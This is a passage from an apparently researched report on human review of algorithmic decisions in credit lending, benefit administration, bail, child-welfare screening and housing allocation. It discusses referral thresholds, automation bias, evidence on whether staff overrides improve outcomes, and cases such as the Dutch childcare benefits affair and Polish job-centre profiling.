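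Their system also has to learn how reliable the model is, and it gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews the case. If it overestimated the model's reliability early on, it could stop referring cases and would then have no data to correct the error. The method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate and refers more cases until it has enough evidence. Saketos and colleagues tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions, with language models giving the first answer. They assumed that the expert is always right, which is unrealistic for a loan officer.

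### How German banks divide the work

Many banks use a simpler version of the referral band. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) interviewed 19 experts about German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt advisers, lawyers and staff of Schufa, the main German credit reference agency. The banks' software combines their own data on an applicant with an outside credit score. It then shows a green light to recommend approval, a red light to recommend refusal, or a yellow light to send the application to a risk analyst.

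Front-desk staff help applicants fill in the form correctly, which matters because input errors can cause an application to fail. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the same interviews, reports that these staff have almost no say when the light is green or red. They could look up the score behind the light but rarely do. When the light is yellow, they can add a recommendation, which the analyst can ignore. Analysts see all the information the bank holds, can depart from the rating, and usually decide only one or two cases a day. Senior managers set the rules that determine the colours.

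If an analyst costs the bank €400 a day and makes two decisions a day, each decision costs €200. For the plumber's loan, even an analyst as good as the better officer would be worth consulting only between about 9.5 and 10.6 per cent. For a loan with ten times the gain and ten times the loss, the band would run from about 4.2 to 17.4 per cent. *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), a review by the German financial supervisor BaFin, found that some banks had fully automated their instalment loans, but none had fully automated building finance, where staff still checked the data and the value of the property. The wider band for larger stakes probably helps to explain this difference. For corporate loans above a certain size, the rules require staff involvement and a second vote.

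The banks' experts told Züger and colleagues that the software followed fixed rules set by managers and involved no machine learning, whereas BaFin found that lenders typically used logistic regression, a statistical method that learns from past loans how much weight to give each characteristic. Both can be true, because a bank can apply fixed rules to a score that someone else calculated statistically. Some front-desk staff called the system "AI", although managers said it was not. Staff who overestimate the software may hesitate to question it.

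The interviews also include examples of good and bad judgement by staff. One adviser had assumed that a couple on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a caseworker said, "That's understandable. Just process it manually" (translation from HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending*, 2025). The same adviser had heard credit staff turn down a business because the bank had once had a default in that sector. A single default is weak evidence that a sector is risky, since some businesses default even in safe sectors. Another interviewee had heard a lender say that it refuses consumer loans when an employee has a bad gut feeling, even if everything looks good on paper.

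Züger and colleagues warn that their interviews cover only a small part of the industry. They did not compare the analysts' decisions with later repayments, so the bankers' stated respect for experience is not evidence that experience improves results. The banks cannot fully check this themselves, because they see defaults only on the loans they grant. If the rules reject a whole group of applicants who are safer than assumed, the bank cannot learn this from its repayment records. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of applicants whose predicted risk is just above the cut-off. With the plumber's figures, 100 loans at a predicted risk of 12 per cent would cost €12,000 in total on average, and less if the group turned out to be safer.

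### Borderline scores and unusual cases

One adviser told the HIIG researchers about a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due. The payment was easily enough to live on until then, but the software recorded that he had no income, which leads to a refusal. His application was unusual but not borderline, so a yellow light would not have helped him.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes these two reasons for withholding a prediction. A case is ambiguous when similar past cases had mixed outcomes, for example when many borrowers with the same income and debts repaid and many did not. A case is novel when it is unlike the examples the model learned from. The referral band catches ambiguous cases because their scores lie near the cut-off. It can miss novel cases, which can have any score because the model applies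 the same weights to them as to everyone else.

An unusual case can also receive a confident approval. Suppose someone sells a house and the proceeds pass through their current account just before they apply for a loan. Software that treats the deposit as monthly income might rate them as exceptionally safe, although they earn very little. A bank that wants its staff to catch such mistakes has to look for unusual records among the confident approvals as well as the confident rejections.

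Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction to distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. For a new loan applicant, the software tests the outcome "will repay" by measuring how unusual it would be compared with past cases, then does the same for "will default". With a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, it rules out an outcome if no more than 5 per cent of cases are at least as unusual. If one outcome remains, the software predicts it. If both remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither remains, the case is novel.

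The 5 per cent is the error rate across all applicants, though a manager could easily misread it as the rate among automatic decisions. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, both outcomes remain for 400, neither remains for 10, and a single outcome remains for 590. The method makes about 50 errors. It cannot be wrong about the 400, and it counts as wrong about all 10 novel cases, so the other 40 or so errors fall among the 590 clear predictions, a rate of about 6.8 per cent. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate. The guarantee depends on new applicants resembling past ones, so it weakens when a bank enters a new market or the economy changes.

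No such method would reliably have flagged the man with the severance payment. Plenty of applicants have no income, so his record looked ordinary. The software lacked the two unusual facts, the payment and the date of his pension, and only someone who learned them could see that the refusal was a mistake. A lender therefore needs a second way of getting applications to a person, one that does not depend on the score. In the German banks, staff look at a red case again only if a front-desk employee notices something exceptional or the customer expressly asks. Someone who applies online does not deal with a front-desk employee and may not know they can ask. The "does not fit" option suggested for benefit forms would help here too, by sending the application to an analyst whatever colour the light is.

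### Who decides what a wrong refusal costs

The bank's formula leaves out most of the harm a refusal does to the plumber, who may lose a year's work without a van, because the gain g is only the bank's profit. The omission matters even more for a benefit, because an agency makes no profit when it pays someone who is entitled. If the agency counted only its own budget, g and the cut-off would both be zero, and it would refuse anyone whose entitlement it doubted at all.

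The law also treats loans and benefits differently. A bank can refuse a loan because default seems likely, but a claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, whatever risk score a statistical model gives the claim. The Robodebt rulings made clear that an estimate is not proof. A benefits agency should therefore use a score only to choose which claims to check, and then decide each claim on its facts.

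Here too, someone has to put a value on each outcome. Let p now stand for the chance that a claimant is not entitled. Suppose a check costs €60 and prevents 60 per cent of wrong payments, each of which would cost €2,000. If the agency counts nothing else, a check is worthwhile when 1,200p is more than 60, which means p is above 5 per cent. But a check also delays payments to entitled families. If the delay costs each family €90 in overdraft fees and late rent, the threshold rises to 11.6 per cent. If the check also leads the agency to refuse 2 per cent of entitled claimants, who lose €3,000 each, the threshold rises to 15.6 per cent.

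The agency's accounts include the €60 and the €2,000 but not the €90 or the €3,000, so managers who look only at the accounts would choose the 5 per cent threshold. Setting the missing amounts is partly a moral choice, because €90 matters more to a family with no savings than to the treasury. Legislators or a minister should set and publish these amounts so that claimants' organisations can dispute them.

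The choice of what to predict can hide a similar judgement. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that a health system used to select patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients who were not black, because of differences in access to care, so the software underestimated how much they would benefit. The fault may have been in the health system's aim, rather than in the developers' choice of a poor measure of need, which is the usual explanation. If the health system mainly wanted to save money, cost was the right thing to predict, and a more accurate model would not have helped.

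### Ranking people for scarce help

A bank can approve every applicant below its cut-off, but a city with 20 free flats can house only 20 households, so the number of flats sets the cut-off. A household ranked fifteenth would get a flat this month but not in a month when only ten are free, even if its circumstances were the same. Its chances also depend on who else applies.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of allocating limited places. Strict ranking gives places to everyone in the highest category, then everyone in the next, until the places run out. Weighted shares give each category a fixed proportion of the places. They applied both to October 2024 data from a large North American city, giving families priority over single adults for permanent housing. Refugees in the city's shelters were more likely than other residents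 to belong to families.

With homes for only 5 per cent of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of other residents. An official may see this as a difference of about one percentage point, but to someone who is not a refugee, refugees appear to have a 26 per cent better chance. Giving 70 per cent of the homes to families and 30 per cent to single adults would halve the relative gap to 13 per cent.

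Relative gaps can become very large when there is little help to share. In another of Moon and Guha's examples, 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help, a ratio of 40 to 1. Raising both rates by one percentage point leaves the absolute gap unchanged but cuts the ratio to about 20 to 1. An agency that reports only percentage-point differences could therefore miss how unequal the system seems to the people in it.

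A gap between refugees and others does not prove that the ranking is wrong. If children suffer more than adults from months in a shelter, housing families first is defensible, even with the gap as a side effect. Weighted shares reduce the gap by housing some single adults while families wait. Moon and Guha chose the 70:30 split arbitrarily for their example, but a real city would have to justify its own. An explicit ranking at least makes such choices visible. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang showing that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explained why.

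Agencies could also use a lottery or serve people in order of arrival. Both methods are easy to understand, but with either one, someone who could safely wait may get housing before someone in acute danger. The city may do better to house the most urgent cases first and then draw lots among households whose scores are too close to distinguish. If a model's scores can easily be off by five points, the city has no good reason to prefer a household with 71 points to one with 70.

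Scarcity also changes how a human review affects other people. A loan officer can approve the plumber after all without anyone else losing a loan, but when a housing worker moves a family from twenty-fifth place to tenth, the household in twentieth place loses its flat. The worker has met the family but probably not the other household, whose file may contain an equally good reason to move up that nobody has asked about. The worker should therefore also review the households near the cut-off before changing the order.

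## How people respond to recommendations, and whether their overrides help

Loan officers and caseworkers who review a case often see the software's recommendation before deciding. The recommendation can change their decision, so their review is not always the independent second opinion that a referral band is meant to provide. They may also override the recommendation by deciding differently, which can correct a mistake or introduce one.

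### Too much trust, too little, or only when it suits

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors that result. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker stops a benefit because of a fraud flag that the file disproves. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a caseworker overlooks a forged payslip in a file the software cleared. The Los Angeles caseworkers whose accuracy halved when a chatbot gave them wrong answers made errors of commission.

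People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person using it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as spotting a fault in a cockpit, where someone could check the right answer. The same researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, where even a good model is often visibly wrong. One bank could have both problems, because checking the hours on a payslip is a diagnostic task and judging whether a borrower will default is a forecast.

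A third pattern is selective adherence, in which reviewers follow advice that matches their own view and dismiss the rest. This is one way that even-handed fraud flags can lead to uneven investigations, as in the earlier example of the framing trap. It can look like healthy independence because the reviewer sometimes overrides the software.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether human reviewers would correct a discriminatory system. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received 100 tokens, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and chose how many to pay back to the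 lender.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic model. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

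The professionals paid little attention to either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without it, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model's advice removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. The generic model's advice led the professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. Even a small influence on each decision can have this effect. If advice raises the share of men chosen over equally good women from 50% to 55%, 1,000 decisions will select 100 more men than women, but nobody making 12 of those decisions would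 notice a change in their own behaviour.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret these results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and say people overrode the fair advice partly to suit their own preferences. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much without advice as with it, so the advice neither strengthened nor suppressed their existing biases. Reviewers in the experiment also had little chance to be useful, because they saw only the six characteristics on the screen and could not phone an applicant or read a letter.

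### When a recommendation makes a mistake less costly

A score of 13 out of 24 is a prediction, while "release this person" is a recommendation, and someone has to decide which scores lead to which recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effects of predictions from those of recommendations by studying bail in Kentucky. Bail sets the conditions on which a defendant can leave jail before trial, and judges often require money.

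Before June 2011, court officers in Kentucky phoned judges with a description of each case, which could include a risk level of low, moderate or high. That month, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from anyone at low or moderate risk, meaning a score below 14. The state did not change how it calculated the scores. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

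Before the change, judges released about 31 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase may have come from the law's new requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants just below the 14-point line. About 16 per cent of defendants near the line would otherwise have received a lenient decision, so the recommendation added five or six per 100.

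Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lowers the penalty a judge faces for being wrong. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of missing court or being rearrested, and expects the blame for that to carry a penalty of 20 points. The expected penalty for leniency is then 3 points. Money bail would keep half of such defendants in jail, and the judge assigns a penalty of 4 points to jailing someone, so the expected penalty for money bail is 2 points and the judge requires it. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency and takes some of the blame for mistakes, so that the judge's penalty for one falls to 12 points. The expected penalty for leniency drops to 1.8 points, and the judge lets the defendant go without changing the estimate of risk.

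Nobody measured blame directly, and some judges may have treated a recommendation from the legislature as an instruction. But new information about risk cannot explain much of the change. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges already knew these defendants were low risk.

The legislature made a policy decision when it set the cutoff at 14. To match how lenient judges already were, it would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. A bank makes a similar choice when it turns an 8 per cent risk of default into a green or yellow light, so it should expect the colour to influence staff separately from the number. Loan officers may be blamed if they approve a red case that defaults, but they will probably hear nothing more if they wrongly refuse a green one.

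### Scores that caseworkers notice

Most studies infer what reviewers were thinking from their decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses transcripts of discussions about 207 reports of child abuse or neglect in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. They were supposed to discuss the report first and then take the score into account.

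Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the middle of the scale useless. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12, and another team reacted the same way to an 8. But an 8 meant low risk, since children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, compared with 35 per cent for those with a 20. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the number out of 20. A display that led with the percentage might have helped them.

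Caseworkers accepted a score without criticism when it agreed with their decision. When it disagreed, they explained it away by saying the software gave too much weight to old records or to alcohol, or lacked information about the family's situation. Some of these objections were fair, since the score didn't reflect what the new report said, but the same was true of the scores they accepted. This selective adherence left the scores with little influence. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome.

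The county had just introduced the tool, staff had received three hours of training, and they knew researchers were recording them. Other evidence suggests more deference. *Routinized Deference* (2025) uses national data to argue that child protection workers under time pressure follow the algorithm by default. It infers this from a fall in the share of investigations that confirm maltreatment, without observing the workers. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that at one child abuse hotline, decisions by less experienced workers matched the scores more closely than decisions by senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Deference may therefore become more common as those staff retire.

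### Outcomes that nobody sees

How often people override software does not show whether they are right to do so. Judging that requires knowing how the cases turned out, and outcomes are recorded only for people whom somebody approved or released. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant commits a new offence on release only if a judge releases the defendant. This is called the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case.

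Suppose a loan officer overrides 80 recommendations in a year, approving 40 people the software would have refused and refusing 40 it would have approved. The software predicted that eight of the 40 people approved would default, but only four do, so the officer may well have known something useful. The 40 people refused never received loans, so the bank can't find out how many would have defaulted, and the officer can go on believing that all of them would have.

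Comparing officers by their default rates does not solve this. An officer who approves only the safest half of applicants will have a lower default rate than a colleague who approves 90 per cent, even if the colleague is better at telling good borrowers from bad.

### How bail judges compared with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around both difficulties. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

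The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, but the judge detained ten of those, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so their defendants were similar and other judges' results can fill the gap. If a very lenient judge released nearly everyone with scores in the same range as those 80, and 13 per cent of them missed court or were rearrested, the algorithm's rate would also have been about 13 per cent. If the first judge's rate was 17 per cent, the algorithm would have done better. Where no judge had released nearly everyone, the researchers drew a line through the results of stricter and more lenient judges and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent.

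They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain than the 90 per cent, with a standard error of 14 points. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, and the more skilful judges generally also had smaller racial disparities.

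The estimates suggest that if the city had released everyone, the rate of misconduct would have been slightly lower, at 14.7 per cent instead of 15.9. That would mean the detained defendants were safer on average than the released ones. The difference is little more than the margin of error, but it does not support the idea that judges were detaining the right people.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its formula similarly, but they differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were much less likely to release people who had no phone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such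 as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges' overrides would help. The only background that did was police work, and former police officers were less likely to be among these judges.

### Overrides that corrected faulty scores

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. It later found that a fault had replaced some of the data with zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with those the software should have shown.

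The workers often noticed that something was wrong. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The outcomes supported their choices. Of the families they investigated, more than half of those with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

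The software marked the highest-scoring cases as "mandatory" investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They still investigated only 66 per cent of the marked cases, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

In a fuller analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found signs of slight automation bias in the cases that needed a supervisor's approval, although the estimate was imprecise. They also warn that the fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that affected the workers' decisions. Most of the errors were small. The outcome also has a selective labels problem, because nobody assessed the families whose reports were closed.

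### Fairness and the choice of comparison

Fogliato and colleagues found that racial disparities in Allegheny County stayed about the same after the score was introduced, but were substantially smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone. This suggests that the workers' discretion made decisions fairer than the algorithm's recommendations.

Two field experiments compared child protection workers who had a risk score with workers who did not. In *Better Together?* (2025), Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others when workers decided without the score, and access to the score halved these disparities. It also reduced the excess investigation of Black children with low scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton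 County. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at highest risk received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

These trials support giving people a score, but they do not show that people should be free to depart from it. A score could improve human decisions even if most overrides made decisions worse, as in the bail study. An agency deciding whether to keep its reviewers has to compare their decisions with the software's, as well as with the decisions they made before they had the software.

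### Discretion in lending

The closest test of overrides in lending is a study of trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company whose software recommends a credit limit for each customer. They gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit using their own expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation.

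Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But discretion reduced credit risk only among very obscure private firms, which had no public accounts and no social media. Social media and similar sources had apparently given the software enough information to make up for missing accounts, whereas earlier research had assumed that all small private firms benefit from a close relationship with a lender.

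Where suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their later sales grew more. Their overrides were mistakes if judged by late payment alone, but may not have been if sales growth is also counted.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans that an algorithm approved made 10.2 per cent more profit than those from the human process, with 6.8 per cent fewer defaults. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complicated ones. This suggests that a bank may get worse results by sending its most complicated cases to staff. A complicated loan may come with plenty of data that a person finds hard to combine. An obscure firm has little data, and a supplier who has dealt with it for years may know more than the software.

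Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, provide some support for this explanation. They studied a Chinese small-business lender where people made lending decisions until 2020, then software alone, and from mid-2023 loan officers who received the software's recommendations. The officers added more profit over those recommendations when they used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to fit into a data field, such as a shopkeeper's reputation with suppliers. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

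### Why the results differ

Access to information the algorithm lacked explains much of the difference in how well people's overrides worked. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so most had little useful information that the algorithm lacked. The Allegheny workers had the phone call itself and could open the county's records. Reviewers in the Commission's experiment had almost no information beyond what the model had already used.

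People are probably better at noticing wrong or missing inputs than at improving on a prediction made from the right ones. When a fault replaces a family's history with zeros, the correct history is still in the records, and a worker who looks can see that the score is too low. But if a defendant's risk of rearrest is correctly scored at 20 per cent, no record shows whether that defendant will be among the one in five who are rearrested. In the earlier case of the man with a severance payment, whose bank recorded that he had no income, his adviser could see the mistake without being good at forecasting.

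Reviewers also need feedback to learn which of their hunches are good. A supplier soon finds out which customers pay late, but a bail judge may never hear how a released defendant behaved, because a different judge generally handles any new arrest. Judges do see the dramatic failures. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by another judge. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower. The weaker judges accounted for the whole effect.

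Finally, researchers define success differently. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 per cent among investigated children after counties adopted risk tools, mainly among Hispanic and Black children and those at low risk. This could mean that caseworkers made fewer unjustified interventions in families, but *Routinized Deference* treats a fall in confirmations as a sign that caseworkers had become worse at analysing cases. We cannot tell which interpretation is right from the number of confirmations, because it does not show how many of the unconfirmed children were in danger.

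### How far bail evidence applies to benefits and loans

Bail is unusually easy to study because the law gives these judges one aim, to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new offences. Lending is fairly similar, since a bank also predicts an event and can later record whether it happened. But loan officers often have more time. The German risk analysts described earlier can spend hours on a case, while a bail judge has a few minutes, so we can't assume that 90 per cent of loan officers make things worse. The study is still good reason for a bank to check whether its experienced staff improve on its scores.

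The bail results are much less relevant to deciding who is entitled to a benefit, because entitlement does not depend on a prediction, and a caseworker who overrides the software may be correcting how it applied the rule. The results are more relevant to choosing which claims to check for fraud.

A benefits agency can also check its refusals in a way that a court or a bank cannot. It can reopen a refused claim and find out whether the person qualified, whereas a court cannot find out how a detained defendant would have behaved. The agency could have experienced caseworkers review 100 overrides in favour of claimants and 100 against them, without seeing the original decision or the software's advice. It could then estimate how often overrides in each direction were mistaken. At an hour per file, the review would take 200 hours.

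### What might make overrides better

One popular proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice, which gives them a reason to read the file and creates a record of their initial view. Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments with this approach have had mixed results. In Douglas County, caseworkers discussed each report before looking at the score, which seems to have protected them from automation bias by making the score almost irrelevant. If forming a first opinion added five minutes to each of the 600 doubtful frailty claims in the earlier example, caseworkers would need 50 more hours. An agency could limit the extra time by using the procedure on a sample, and could ask a second caseworker to look whenever the first opinion differs sharply from the software's recommendation.

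Asking people to question the advice may work better. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI system's recommendations critically. A general warning may not be enough. The professionals in the Commission's experiment knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate but still followed it as often as the fair one. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so how much the warning helped is unknown.

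Agencies can also make overrides harder, as Allegheny County did by requiring a supervisor's approval. Among cases with a true score high enough for the "mandatory" mark, the share that workers investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the county introduced the tool. But the approval requirement also makes wrong recommendations harder to override. Requiring a reason takes less effort, but a reason such as "flight risk" gives a court very little information. Asking decision-makers what relevant information they have that the software lacks would be more useful, although none of these studies tested it.

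Explaining the score is a less certain remedy. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if the Allegheny software had displayed the data behind each score, workers might have spotted the zeros, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. The researchers think it helped that workers could still open those records and had learned to make decisions before the score existed. An agency could preserve that skill by having new staff decide some cases without a score, though training would take longer and some decisions may be worse.

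The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. But one person's data may be mostly noise. If a loan officer approves 100 people against the software's advice and 15 per cent default, the standard error of that default rate is about 3.6 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap between the bail judges and the algorithm. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably assess most judges individually.

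A bank could learn more from its records by grouping overrides by reason instead of by officer. Suppose officers across its branches approved 400 applicants because each had a signed contract starting the next month, and those borrowers repaid more often than their scores predicted. The bank can then add a question about future contracts to its application form. If borrowers approved because an officer had a good feeling about them repay less often than predicted, the bank can stop accepting that reason. Refusals based on a bad feeling are harder to check unless the bank approves a random sample of them, as suggested earlier for applicants just above the cut-off.

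## Authority, time and incentives of frontline staff

A caseworker may be certain that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. The software usually has an override button, but caseworkers may have no legal power to choose another outcome, lack the relevant facts or the time to look for them, or expect trouble afterwards. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) counts a person's involvement as intervention only if that person has the competence and authority to change the output. In an editorial, Wagner (2025) also asks what options and data reviewers receive, whether they have enough time, and who is liable for what they decide.

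Time limits alone can lead a caseworker to accept wrong recommendations. Suppose a caseworker has six hours to close 12 cases. Accepting the software's recommendation takes 20 minutes, but overriding it takes 80, because the caseworker has to phone the claimant, write down reasons and find a supervisor. Overriding two recommendations and accepting ten takes the full six hours. If the software is wrong about four of the 12 claimants, the caseworker can correct two of the mistakes but must accept the other two or miss the target.

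### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents got into trouble over childcare benefit, largely because officials and judges believed the law left them no choice. This benefit is separate from the largely automated child benefit described earlier. The tax authority paid it in advance, parents added their own contribution, and the authority checked afterwards. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit.

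Take a parent whose childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000. She had to pay the other €2,000 herself but could prove she had paid only €1,800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000. Under a proportional rule, her recognised costs would have been €11,800 and her benefit €9,833, so she would have had to repay €167.

The highest court for these disputes, part of the Council of State, upheld full repayment for years. An official who thought a demand for €10,000 was absurd therefore had to go against settled case law to ask for less. Officials often lacked information too. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a risk model chose which applications they should check, and that they got no explanation for a high score.

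Some people inside the authority objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, advised that it had wronged a group of about 300 parents and should compensate them. Managers did not act on the advice, and Palmen did not have the power to correct the mistake herself.

In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the tax authority could take account of what a parent had actually paid and weigh the consequences before reclaiming money. The relevant wording of the statute had not changed, so on this reading officials had always had this discretion. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020, and that December a parliamentary inquiry criticised legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year the court's own review concluded that the court had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

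A hardship clause gives officials authority, but it doesn't give them time, or practice in deciding what counts as hardship. An official who has demanded full repayment for ten years also needs to hear from a manager that a smaller demand is now acceptable.

### Polish caseworkers who disagreed with an algorithm

In Polish job centres, by contrast, staff could depart from the software but were reluctant to. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes a profiling algorithm that advised caseworkers from 2014 to 2019 on how to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to training and other programmes. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of unemployed people were in a group that the rules excluded from most programmes, and they could not appeal against the profile.

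Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that many staff were critical of the algorithm but unwilling to overrule it openly. Policy and organisational factors, including electronic surveillance and working conditions, contributed to this. Some staff worked around the system without formally correcting it. For example, a caseworker might rephrase a question until the answer produced the profile that seemed right. The client gets a better result, but the records show no override, so a manager reading them could conclude that staff agree with the algorithm.

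Earlier research mostly attributed weak oversight to the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. *How Context Matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the same algorithm, identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shape what frontline staff can do. The remedy depends on the cause, because training on automation bias may help a caseworker who trusts the score too much, but it will not help one whose manager asks why the office has so many overrides.

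Caseworkers cannot create a place on a training course by overriding an automated decision. In Poland in 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in an active programme. A caseworker who moved someone into a better group therefore often only improved that person's place in the queue.

### ALLEGRO and broad discretion

Germany's ALLEGRO system left staff much more room for discretion. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, by Well, Currie and Stewart, examines how job centres used it to administer ALG II, then the country's basic means-tested unemployment benefit. A caseworker gathers and enters the facts, ALLEGRO calculates the entitlement, and the caseworker checks the result, sometimes with a second member of staff. The software does not predict anything about the claimant.

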